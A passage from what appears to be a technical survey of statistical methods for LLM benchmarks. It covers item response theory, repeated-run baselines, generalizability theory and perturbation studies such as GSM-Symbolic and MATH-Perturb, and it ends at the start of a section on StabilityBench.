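Benchmarks usually have more items than there are models to answer them. The HarmBench analysis used only 81 models to estimate correlations among 398 items, which form about 79,000 pairs. Discrimination estimates are the least reliable as a result. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues divided their models into halves, chose the 25 most discriminating HarmBench items in one half, and found that these items kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other. The figure for the safety benchmark AdvBench was 28%.

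When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added priors that rule out extreme values, the shares rose to 76% and 68%. Such priors make a single set of estimates more dependable, but in a comparison of two conditions they would pull both discrimination estimates towards a common value and could hide a real change.

Ceiling effects leave little to analyse even when there are enough models. Stewart and colleagues began with four datasets of harmful requests but could use only HarmBench, because models passed 92% to 94% of the items in the other three. Items that every model passes have no finite difficulty estimate, so analysts usually remove them. In a perturbation study, this could discard the clearest evidence. If all 40 models answer a question correctly and 20 of them fail it after "Are you sure?", the question has become harder to get right, but an item response model can't measure the shift without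 an estimate of the original difficulty. Comparing each model's two answers directly avoids this problem.

Preston Botter, who co-wrote the HarmBench study, discusses eight open problems of this field in *Large language model benchmarks as measurement systems* (2026). The HarmBench study cites this article on how well item parameters can be recovered from related models and how to choose anchors and estimate uncertainty when groups are small. The study adds that simpler methods such as Mantel-Haenszel are also subject to these problems.

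### Repeated runs and personas as test-takers

Zeinfeld and colleagues enlarged a small sample by running each model many times, but 20 runs of six chatbots are not equivalent to 120 students. Suppose each chatbot gives the same answer to a question in all 20 runs and has a 50% chance of being right, like a student of equal ability. There is then no DIF, but exactly three of the six chatbots will be right only 31% of the time. In the other 69% of cases, at least 80 of the 120 answers will be right or at least 80 will be wrong. A test that treats the answers as independent would then give a p-value below 0.001 and report DIF.

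Real chatbots vary somewhat between runs, so the actual false-alarm rate would be lower. The check with randomly chosen students could not reveal the problem because those students answered independently. A better check would draw six students and copy each one's answers 20 times.

Repeated runs also cause a problem for factor analysis. If a researcher asks each question in a new conversation, a model's seventh answer to one question has no connection with its seventh answer to another. Putting them in one row of the response matrix wrongly treats them as one test-taker's answers, and the items will correlate only by chance. In many cases there is no variation to analyse. Sühr and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when not given personas, gave almost the same answers every time, even at a temperature of 1.

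Repeated runs of the same language model are still useful. They give a more precise estimate of its success rate on each item, and the analyst can include them in a mixed-effects model as observations nested within each language model. If the question is only how one particular language model reacts to pushback, its runs are the right unit to sample, but they don't show how other models would react.

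The variation that personas produce comes from the descriptions the researcher wrote. If a model answers arithmetic questions as an accountant and then as an eight-year-old, the difference in scores mostly reflects how the model portrays those people. Factors estimated from such data describe one model's role-playing and need not match the factors that distinguish one model from another. A sample of personas makes sense when the researcher wants to know how one model's behaviour varies with its assigned role.

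Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, avoided the issue by treating each of 17 models as one individual. They left out factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha because it is unclear what a proper sample of language models would be. Instead, they compared scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality with the models' behaviour in related tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women, which requires no factor model. The scores did not predict the behaviour, and for sexism and racism the correlations were negative.

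### Access to item-level results

All methods that examine individual items need the full response matrix, but developers often publish only averages. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* covers 4,395 models, far more than any of the DIF studies, but has only their average scores on 19 benchmarks. These averages can show how benchmarks relate to one another, but not which items changed.

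*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should publish item-level results by default, and introduces OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The collection is less useful for testing invariance and item functioning than these totals suggest, because the average item has about 67 responses and the number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252.

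OpenEval's format suits perturbation studies well because it stores the original item separately from the exact input the model received. An analyst could therefore link each altered question to its original if the same models answered both under otherwise equal settings.

Published items may end up in the training data of later models, so a developer could instead release only the table of right and wrong answers, with a code for each item and condition. Other researchers could use the table to test for DIF, but they could not read a flagged item to find out why it functioned differently.

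## Repeated runs and run-to-run instability

Factor models and DIF tests usually use one answer per model, item and version, which can't reveal run-to-run instability. Suppose ten models have the same ability and six of them answer an item correctly. Each model might have a 60% chance of success on every attempt, or six models might always solve the item and four never do. An item response model fits both cases equally well. If the researcher asks the question again, about five of the results will change in the first case and none in the second.

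An invariance test compares success rates between versions at a given level of ability. It can pass even if the models answer one version consistently and change their answers to the other from run to run. The strict invariance test also compares residual variances, but the residual mixes run-to-run chance with each model's knowledge of the specific item. To separate the two, a researcher needs several answers from each model to each version.

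### A baseline for degradation and flip rates

Repeated runs are particularly important for the degradation rate, the share of originally correct items that become wrong, because some correct answers turn wrong even when nobody alters the question. Suppose a model always answers half of the items correctly and has a 60% chance of success on each of the others. A researcher runs the unaltered benchmark twice. The expected accuracy is 80% both times, but only the uncertain items can change:

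degradation rate = (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.8 = 15%

flip rate = 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 24%

A perturbation study that reported these two figures would have found no effect beyond noise. Two measures in later sections depend on this kind of comparison: StabilityBench's degradation rates and the split of a model's losses into aptitude and unreliability.

The baseline can't be worked out from accuracy alone, as three models with the same accuracy show:

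| Chance of success | Accuracy | Degradation rate on re-running | Flip rate on re-running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on four fifths of the items, 0% on the rest | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% on half of the items, 60% on the rest | 80% | 15% | 24% |
| 80% on every item | 80% | 20% | 32% |

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, collected the data needed for such baselines. They had four open models answer every item of four benchmarks 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. Their statistical model gives each item its own chance of success, so that

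run variance = accuracy × (1 − accuracy) − variance of the items' chances of success

The flip rate on re-running is twice the run variance, and the degradation rate, the share of correct answers that turn wrong, is the run variance divided by the accuracy. From the published averages and standard errors, we estimate that re-running Qwen 2.5 7B would turn about 4% of its correct answers wrong on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K and about 36% on the reasoning benchmark MuSR. A degradation rate of 30% would therefore be alarming on GSM8K but unremarkable on MuSR.

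The calculation assumes that answers within a run vary independently. If so, the gap between the best and worst of 50 runs should be about 2.3 points for Qwen on GSM8K, which is what Zhang and colleagues observed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap should be about 3 points, but they observed 18.6. Something, perhaps a technical fault, must have affected many answers in the same run, so a single re-run can be a misleading baseline.

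Some software also returns a stored answer when it receives the same request twice. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of benchmarks scored by language models, reports that 99.8% of its repeated judgments were at first stored copies of earlier ones. An analyst who missed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

### Repeating the altered version too

Re-running only the original can miss a real effect. Suppose a perturbation raises the same model's chance of success from 60% to 90% on half of the uncertain items and lowers it to 30% on the other half. Accuracy stays at 80%, and the degradation rate (15%) and flip rate (24%) between the two versions are the same as in the unaltered re-run, even though the chance of success has shifted by 30 percentage points on half of all items.

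The researcher can detect these shifts by running the altered version twice as well. If an item's chance of success is p in the original and q in the altered version, then

flip rate between versions − average re-run flip rate of the two versions = average of (p − q)²

In the example, the altered version has a re-run flip rate of 15%, so the two baselines average 19.5%. The flip rate between versions is 4.5 points higher, which corresponds to a typical shift of about 21 percentage points per item. Gains and losses can't cancel in this excess because the shifts are squared, but they can in the degradation rate, whose excess over the baseline is an average of p − q weighted towards items the model was likely to answer correctly.

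Two runs of each version are enough to estimate these averages over a few hundred items, but not to study single items. If a model answers an item correctly 60% of the time, its estimated success rate on that item has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five runs, and still 9 points with 30.

These baselines apply when the model answers the original and the altered question in separate conversations. When asked "Are you sure?", the model can see its first reply, so its second reply isn't an independent attempt. A model that copies its earlier answer when nobody objects would have a flip rate near zero, so an independent re-run would set the baseline too high. The neutral request to repeat the answer is a fairer comparison.

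The researcher also has to decide where each repetition starts. Regenerating only the second reply shows how consistently the model responds to the challenge after the same first reply. Repeating the whole conversation also captures variation in the first reply.

### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory extends this comparison to several sources of variation at once. Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced it in 1963 to replace the single error term of classical test theory with separate terms for sources such as raters, tasks and occasions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on ratings by language models, explains the theory's terms. The analyst first chooses the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores should tell apart. The other sources of variation, such as prompts and runs, are called facets. A G-study estimates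 how much variance each facet contributes, and a D-study uses those estimates to predict how reliable a different design would be.

In a perturbation study of one language model, the split is

variance of scores = item + condition + item × condition + run

The item part of the variance reflects stable differences in difficulty. The condition part reflects the average rise or fall in scores after the perturbation, and the item × condition part reflects differences in how much individual items shift, which a DIF analysis also tests for. The run part reflects run-to-run instability. With several language models, the analyst adds a part for differences between models and further interactions. A large model × condition part means that the perturbation hurts some models more than others, as it would if some were less likely to change their answers under pushback.

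In the example with opposite shifts, the total variance of the right/wrong scores is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Items account for 32% of this variance, condition for 0%, the interaction between them for 7% and runs for 61%. With only one run of each version, the researcher could not separate the interaction from the run variance. They could then easily attribute the combined 68% to the perturbation, which accounts for only 7%.

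Repeated runs alone aren't enough either. Kishore simulated three language models rating 120 emails written by language learners, using four versions of the rating prompt. Agreement between five runs of the same model and prompt was about 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The generalizability coefficient is the variance of interest divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. It was only 0.74 for a single rating when differences between prompts and models counted as error. Averaging five runs raised it to 0.78, while averaging four ratings from two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Because the data are artificial, they illustrate the method but don't show how real models behave.

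More items don't solve this problem. Anand treats the systems under test as the object of measurement and shows that, with one judge, the coefficient can't rise above a ceiling, however many items the benchmark has. The same algebra applies to a benchmark with a single prompt format:

highest possible coefficient = model variance / (model variance + model × format variance)

If the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each format shifts individual models' accuracies up or down with a standard deviation of 5 points, repeated runs cannot raise reliability above 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8. Raising that limit requires testing the models on more formats.

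### Three studies with different shares

Published estimates of how much score variance comes from prompts and repeated runs seem to conflict. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied 15 perturbations, including typos, extra quotation marks, personas and paraphrases, to six multiple-choice benchmarks. It tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models, and split the variance of each model's right/wrong scores into an item part and a prompt part. Prompts accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models and over 25% for the two commercial ones.

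Romanou and colleagues ran each version in Brittlebench only once, so the variance they attribute to prompts includes run-to-run variance and is an upper bound on the effect of the perturbations. The overestimate could be large. In the data from Zhang and colleagues, re-running unaltered questions accounts for roughly a sixth of the variance in Llama 3.1 70B's scores on the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro and about two fifths on GSM8K. The share is probably smaller for the same model in Brittlebench, because Romanou and colleagues assume their settings are close to deterministic, but they had no repeated runs to check this.

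The same gap affects their finding that a single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. The ranking may also change when the same unperturbed items are run again. *ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) repeated each test 30 times and found that on one benchmark the best of four models outscored its nearest competitor in only 88% of paired runs.

ReasonBENCH covers 12 models and ten reasoning strategies, such as searching through several lines of thought, on six tasks. "Repeat effects" accounted for 0.6% of the variance in the comparison of models and 1.2% in the comparison of strategies, while 26.7% and 24.8% remained unexplained. A repeat effect here is a shift in the whole run's score, so it can be small even when many single answers change between runs, because independent changes mostly cancel out in that score. In the earlier example,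 where the model is sure of half of the items, the run part makes up 75% of the variance in single answers. In a run of 100 such items, the same noise gives the average score a variance of 0.12 / 100 = 0.0012, which is 0.75% of the total variance in single answers.

The unexplained quarter is therefore more relevant. The analysis already accounted for how well each system does on each item, so most of the remainder is probably variation in single answers between runs. Some of it may come from scoring, since a language model judged the answers on one task. Better prompts and answer parsing raised the strategies' average scores but left the confidence intervals about as wide as before, so a prompt change can affect accuracy without affecting run-to-run noise.

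Messing (2026) reports a much smaller role for prompts in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. On the knowledge benchmark MMLU, differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance, while all prompt-related components together accounted for 2.7%. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt wordings.

However, Messing splits the variance of the estimated average, whereas Brittlebench splits the variance of single scores. Averaging reduces some parts more than others:

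variance of the average = item / items + condition / conditions + interaction / (items × conditions) + run / (items × conditions × runs)

The MMLU analysis used 200 items, four prompts, three models, three temperatures and eight runs, which gives 288 answers per item. With that many answers, the share of variance due to runs in the earlier example would fall from 75% to about 1%, even though the model's behaviour would not change. Messing notes a similar effect on the safety benchmark AILuminate, where run noise was large for single items but contributed less than 0.5% to the variance of the average.

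| | Brittlebench | ReasonBENCH | Messing on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per version | 1 | 30 | 8 |
| Variance that the study splits | One model's single scores | Single scores across systems and tasks | The estimated average |
| Where changes in single answers between runs appear | In the prompt part | Mostly in the unexplained part | In the run part, divided by the number of answers |

The percentages are therefore not comparable, and "half" in Brittlebench doesn't contradict 2.7% in Messing's analysis. The percentages also depend on the choice of perturbations. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that harsher perturbations would automatically increase the prompt part of their variance, and their typos are much harsher than Messing's changes of wording. The studies would be easier to compare if they also published each part of the variance for single answers in its original units. Readers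 could then calculate the shares for any number of items, versions and runs.

### When versions count as interchangeable

Averaging over prompt versions makes sense only if the versions measure the same construct. Messing makes this a condition and requires all versions to keep the same task, answer format and scoring. Kishore treats a rewording that adds a criterion as a different instrument.

The condition had a large effect on Messing's result. A fifth MMLU prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded this prompt because it changed the answer format. Including it and marking the cut-off responses wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. The exclusion is reasonable, but the variance analysis could not have justified it, because the share could equally be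 large if models were very sensitive to a valid wording.

Romanou and colleagues had human annotators and a language model check their riskiest perturbations. In these checks, 99.8% of 2,400 altered questions kept the information needed for the original answer. A question can keep that information and still not be equivalent to the original, as with the car journey given in minutes. HumanEval, a programming benchmark they tested separately, is an extreme case. Altering the words in its prompts cut a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied split words such as "numbe r" into their programs, which then didn't run. These versions arguably test whether a model repairs damaged text as well as whether it can program.

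Generalizability theory starts from the assumption that conditions are interchangeable, and invariance tests examine that assumption. Suppose one model scores 90% on the original questions and 50% after pushback, while another scores 70% on both. If the analyst treats the two conditions as interchangeable, both models average 70%, and more runs only make those averages more precise. A G-study would show a large model × condition variance component, but it wouldn't show whether that component is measurement error or a difference in steadiness. Invariance tests and a separate measure of steadiness can help distinguish the two. If steadiness explains the difference, the analyst should report two scores.

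Agreement between versions isn't sufficient evidence either. Kishore built a preference for long emails into all the simulated language-model ratings. Because every model and prompt shared this preference, the analysis counted it as part of the true differences between emails, and the coefficient remained high. Detecting the preference required a comparison with human ratings.

Repeated runs help to interpret an invariance test. When the strict test shows larger residual variance after a perturbation, the models may be answering less consistently, or their success may depend more on knowledge specific to each item. Greater run-to-run variation would support the first explanation. If the models give the same answers in every run, the second is more likely, and the researcher should look at which items each model gets wrong.

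## Experiments that change wording or numbers

Researchers can edit the words or numbers of a question, measure how the new version differs from the old one, and test whether that difference predicts which answers are wrong.

### New names and numbers in school mathematics

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on these 5,000 problems than on the 100 originals. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1% and Phi-2 from 53% to 41.4%, while GPT-4o scored almost the same (95% and 94.9%). Changing only the names had little effect on average scores, but changing the numbers lowered them more. They hypothesised that the language models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated solution steps from their training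 data. They also suspected that some of the original problems had leaked into that data.

New numbers also change the correct answer, so most of these edits are not perturbations in the narrow sense, although the solution method stays the same.

The significance test treats the score on the 100 original questions as exact, but that score depends partly on which numbers the questions contain. Phi-3.5-mini's scores on the 50 new sets have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so its original score is about 1.7 standard deviations above their average, which is high but not extraordinary for a single set. The test instead measures the gap against the standard error of the average, which is 3.4 divided by the square root of 50, and so reports a gap of 12 standard errors.

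*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024) applied Fisher's exact test to the published averages and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new problems, while one, Llama 3 8B, did significantly better. Even this count is doubtful because the published table appears to contain a copying error. Several base models have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new problems as their instruction-tuned versions (both versions of Llama 3 8B have 74.6 ± 2.94, for example). Two of the four significant results, the rise for Llama 3 8B and a 24-point fall for Gemma 7B, come from such pairs.

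### A baseline for each problem

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again. Gemma 7B now scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the new problems, and Llama 3 8B fell from 55.0% to 47.4%, so neither of the two suspicious results reappeared. For each language model, they fitted a mixed model to the single answers:

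log-odds of a correct answer = problem's baseline + effect of the new version

The baseline allows some problems to be much harder than others, so the analysis compares each new version with its own original. Długosz and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by refitting the model to 2,000 random samples of templates.

Nineteen of the 20 models were less accurate on the new problems, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The drop was significant at the 5% level for eight models. After correction for testing 20 models, only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

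The models with nonsignificant results may also have been affected. With only 100 original answers per model, a sizeable drop can miss significance, as Llama 3 8B Instruct's 7.1-point drop did (p = 0.078). Nearly every model did worse on the replacements, which suggests a real difference between the two sets of problems. This is weaker evidence about the models, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those happen to contain convenient numbers, every model will tend to do worse on the replacements.

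### Larger numbers

The new problems contain larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues compared the integers in the two sets and found that the share below a given size is up to 12 percentage points lower in the new problems.

ICLR Blogposts had already reported a template that cannot produce the problem it was made from. In the original problem, a collection of 62 toys consists of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls, so there are 14 balls. In the template, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200.

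Długosz and colleagues measured number size by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the integers in a problem, so that each extra digit adds about 1. The toy problem's integers (31, 8, 9 and 62) give 5.1. A new version with 60, 40, 50 and 300 gives 7.6. They then added this measure to the model:

log-odds of a correct answer = problem's baseline + effect of the new version + weight × number size

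For Phi-3.5-mini, each additional unit of number size multiplied the odds of success by 0.74. An increase from 5.1 to 7.6 would roughly halve the odds, lowering an 87% chance of success to about 76%. This estimate comes mostly from comparing different new versions of the same problem, so it hardly depends on whether the model has memorized the original.

The table lists the eight models whose drop was significant. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the new versions were no harder than the originals.

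| Model | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on new versions | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after allowing for number size | Still significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
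| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

In four of the eight models, the drop is no longer significant once the analysis controls for number size, but this doesn't mean that number size explains the drop. On the logarithmic scale, number size accounts for about half of the drop in Phi-3.5-mini and 40% in Mistral. It accounts for only about a fifth in Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B Instruct, whose results were already close to the significance threshold. It accounts for none of the drop in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B.

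Długosz and colleagues also had the eight models write a short Python program for each problem, so that a computer did the arithmetic. The effect of number size was no longer significant in any model. Phi-2's accuracy on the new versions rose from 39.7% to 66.6%, while its accuracy on the originals hardly changed (60% to 63%). If Phi-2 had done well on the originals because it had memorized their solutions, the unfamiliar format should have lowered its accuracy on them. Its lower accuracy on the new versions without Python was therefore probably due to calculation errors.

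The evidence about the other models is less clear. Długosz and colleagues attribute the drops of Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral to patterns learned in training, partly because the drops were not significant under any other prompt format. But when only the wording of the worked examples in the prompt changed, Gemma 2 9B still lost 5.5 points, with an odds ratio of 0.50 instead of 0.43. A p-value of 0.11 does not show that the drop disappeared. Długosz and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity to format could also explain such results.

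Mirzadeh and colleagues thought arithmetic errors were unlikely to matter much, since models calculate almost perfectly with numbers of this size. In the written solutions of Gemma 2 9B Instruct, 98.9% of the equations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new problems. But small error rates add up over several equations. If a solution takes four equations and one mistake spoils it, the chance of a flawless calculation falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. This 2.3-point drop is a large part of the 3.4-point drop in accuracy that Długosz and colleagues measured for this model.

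### Difficulty or context sensitivity

If larger numbers cause the errors, a new version with small numbers should be about as easy as the original, whatever names it contains. If the model is sensitive to context, its success should also change when only the names change. Changing only the names is therefore the cleanest test of context sensitivity in the 2024 study, and it had the smallest effect on the average.

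Mirzadeh and colleagues replied to their statistical critics that individual problems matter more than averages here. They argued that changing the names in a problem shouldn't affect whether a solver gets it right, since that should depend on whether it understands the problem. Yet Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed renamed versions of problems it had solved. This is a good argument for looking at single items, and variation between runs could hardly explain the changes, since the open models always output their most probable next word. The failures show some sensitivity to context, but not that the model can't reason. People also make occasional slips on easy problems, though Mirzadeh and colleagues expect these to be very rare.

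Number size doesn't measure only difficulty either, since its effect differs between models. The odds ratio per unit ranged from 0.74 for Phi-3.5-mini to 1.09 for Llama 3 8B, where the effect was not significant. The Rasch model assumes that a harder item is harder for everyone. Here, larger numbers seem to also test a second trait, calculation accuracy, which varies between models. If, as ICLR Blogposts argued, only translating the text into operations counts as reasoning, this trait distorts the score. But if the benchmark is meant to show how often a model solves school problems correctly, calculation is part of what it should measure.

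If the original items had leaked, the results would need another interpretation. A model that remembers an original item solves it more easily than its ability would allow, so the original would be faulty and the new version would measure ability better.

### A clause that doesn't matter

In another part of the 2024 study, Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant clause to each problem. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% without the clause to 63.1% with it, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18.0%. In an ICLR Blogposts analysis, the drop from the scores on the original problems was significant for all 25 models. Neither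 chance nor number size plausibly explains losses this large.

The main objection is that the clause makes the instruction unclear. People seldom mention a detail for no reason, so a reader may conclude that the questioner wants the small kiwis left out. This objection is more convincing for some problems than for others. In one, the solver must work out how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The word "if" makes the donation look like a condition, so subtracting the donated food is understandable. In another, the solver must work out what Liam should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The model o1-preview applied last year's prices, which is simply a mistake.

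Mirzadeh and colleagues also put eight solved problems in the prompt, each containing an irrelevant clause that its solution ignored. These examples should have made it clear that such clauses were to be ignored, but Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Ambiguity is therefore probably not the whole explanation, at least for these two small models.

More recent models do much better when the clause is clearly irrelevant. In March 2026, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, then a frontier model, answered 945 problems of this kind, newly written because the original set was unavailable. The drop was about as large as in 2024. But GPT-5.5 judged the added clause irrelevant in only 117 of the problems, and on those the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss. In one of the rejected problems, three of a player's three-point baskets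 are changed to two-pointers after a review, which arguably changes the score.

A sample of 117 problems is too small to reliably detect a true drop of 3 or 4 points, but large enough to detect one of 30. The filter is a more serious weakness, because a language model may label a clause ambiguous for the same reason that the clause misleads other models, and the filter would then remove their errors along with the ambiguity. When a second language model did the filtering, 36% of the problems remained instead of 12%. The two models' labels agreed only weakly, though the drops were close to zero with both. Human judgements of the clauses would be better evidence.

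### The same method or a new one

Unlike *GSM-Symbolic*, which keeps the method of solution constant, *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) deliberately changed it. Twelve doctoral students took problems from the hardest level of the competition-mathematics benchmark MATH and wrote two new versions of each, with as few edits as possible. One version could still be solved by the original method, and the other needed a different, harder one. The correct answer changed in both. After quality checks, 279 problems remained.

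| Model | Originals | Same method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

Whether the original problem came from MATH's public training set or its test set partly explains the small drop on same-method versions. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 45.1% to 35.4% on versions of training problems but rose from 24.4% to 26.1% on versions of test problems. MetaMath-13B's fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the first group and rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the second. The models probably had an advantage on originals they had seen in training, because edits that confused them should have lowered accuracy on both groups.

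Some models also scored lower on modified versions of test problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by 7 points. There are only 115 such problems, so this could be chance.

The large drop on new-method versions is hard to interpret from the scores alone because Huang and colleagues deliberately made these problems harder, so they read the errors. In one original problem, three of ten people around a table are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the new version, the three present in a specific order, and the first and third presenters must both sit next to the second. The second presenter must then sit in the middle, which is true of only a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the new version wrong in ten of 20 attempts, and in three of those it solved the original problem instead.

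Errors that repeat the original item's answer suggest memorisation, because a remembered method tends to produce that answer, whereas harder problems produce wrong answers of all sorts. In a sample of 20 errors per model, Huang and colleagues attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. The o1-mini figure is based on eight errors out of 20, so the true share could plausibly be between 20% and 60%.

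### Synonyms and sentence structure

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) used edits that were supposed to change neither the method nor the answer. A language model replaced words with synonyms in one version of each question and rearranged the sentences in another, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones. Across 23 models, accuracy on MMLU fell by an average of 7.72 percentage points with synonyms and 1.64 points with rearranged sentences. Kostić and colleagues concluded that language models depend more on surface word patterns than on abstract linguistic competence.

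One of the paper's examples suggests another explanation. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs". The synonym version changes the answer to "Ladder of necessities" and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". These options are names of psychological concepts, and replacing the words in a name with synonyms usually doesn't produce another name for the same concept. A psychology student would probably find the new version harder too. The rewriting model was instructed to keep technical terms, but it evidently didn't always do so.

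Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU than smaller ones, which Kostić and colleagues interpret as lower robustness. But a model that already guesses on most questions has little to lose. Suppose the synonyms make one question in six unanswerable, so that every model has to guess among four options. The expected loss is then

loss = (original accuracy − 25%) / 6

For Llama 3.3 70B, which started at 80.4%, the formula predicts a loss of 9.2 points, and the actual loss was 9.3. For Gemma 3 4B (57.2%) it predicts 5.4 points against an actual 5.7, and for Gemma 3 1B (38.8%) it predicts 2.3 against 2.7. The formula fits some models less well, such as Qwen3 4B, which lost 9.7 points instead of the predicted 6.8. Still, damaged questions could produce most of the pattern even if large models were just as robust as small ones.

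The rankings support the same conclusion. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the original MMLU ranking and the synonym ranking was 0.98, so only about three of the 253 pairs of models changed order. For the new sentence structures it was 0.99. Synonyms therefore lowered the scores without favouring particular models, as one would expect if the questions had become harder. The same pattern would also appear if all models were about equally sensitive to unusual wording.

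Rankings were less stable on a reading-comprehension benchmark and a medical one, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. Both have far fewer questions than MMLU, and without a second run of the original questions, we can't tell how much of the change in rankings the synonyms caused.

### Questions made harder on purpose

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, used item response theory to produce altered questions instead of to check them. They had 35 language models answer 2,000 difficult mathematics questions and estimated each question's difficulty with the Rasch model. From these estimates, they trained a ranking program that predicts from the text of two questions which one is harder. They then trained a language model to rewrite questions, rewarding it when the result was harder according to the ranker and correct according to GPT-5-mini:

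reward for difficulty = P(new question harder) − P(original harder)

If the ranker gives a rewrite a 90% chance of being harder and the original a 10% chance, the reward is 0.8.

Li and colleagues trained a model to rewrite questions to make them harder, then applied it to 70 competition problems. Across 26 models, accuracy fell by an average of 21.73% relative to each model's original score. They interpret this as limited robustness, but the lower scores mainly show that the rewritten problems were harder, as intended.

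Measuring the questions' difficulty could make the comparison more informative. For a model with ability 2, the Rasch model predicts that raising an item's difficulty from 0 to 1 lowers the chance of success from 88% to 73%, a relative drop of 17%. Only a larger drop would be a sign of something other than difficulty. The ranker can't supply that prediction because it estimates which question is harder but not by how many logits. A researcher would have to calibrate the new questions on one group of models and test the prediction on another. With only 35 models, the difficulty estimates would still be imprecise.

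### Measured features and judgements of meaning

A reviewer's judgment that two questions have the same meaning doesn't predict which of 50 versions will be hardest, or by how much, and the physics students' boat problem showed that a reviewer can miss an extra step. Researchers can use a measured property, such as number size, to predict how hard every version will be, then test those predictions on new data. They can also use it to show that two versions with different meanings are equally hard, as same-method problems often seem to be when the originals were not in the training set.

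But a property helps only if it captures what makes the question hard. Długosz and colleagues point out that their measure leaves out fractions, decimals, the complexity of the operations and how a model splits numbers into tokens. In a separate test of plain addition, published in ICLR Blogposts, each carried digit lowered the log-odds of a correct sum by 0.21 for Llama 3 8B Instruct but had no clear effect on Phi-3.5-mini. Two problems with numbers of the same size can therefore differ in difficulty for one model but not for another.

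These studies leave other useful properties unmeasured. One is how familiar each new phrase in the synonym questions is, which a researcher could estimate from how often the phrase occurs in ordinary text. Another is the share of careful human readers who would use each irrelevant clause in their calculation. Exposure in training is even harder to measure because developers rarely publish their training data, and the split between MATH's training and test problems is only a rough substitute.

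## Experiments that place benchmark questions in conversations

Researchers can also leave a question's text unchanged and add conversation around it. The question's wording then can't explain a lower score, but the added turns may contain hints, false statements or new requests. Other experiments split the question across several turns.

### StabilityBench

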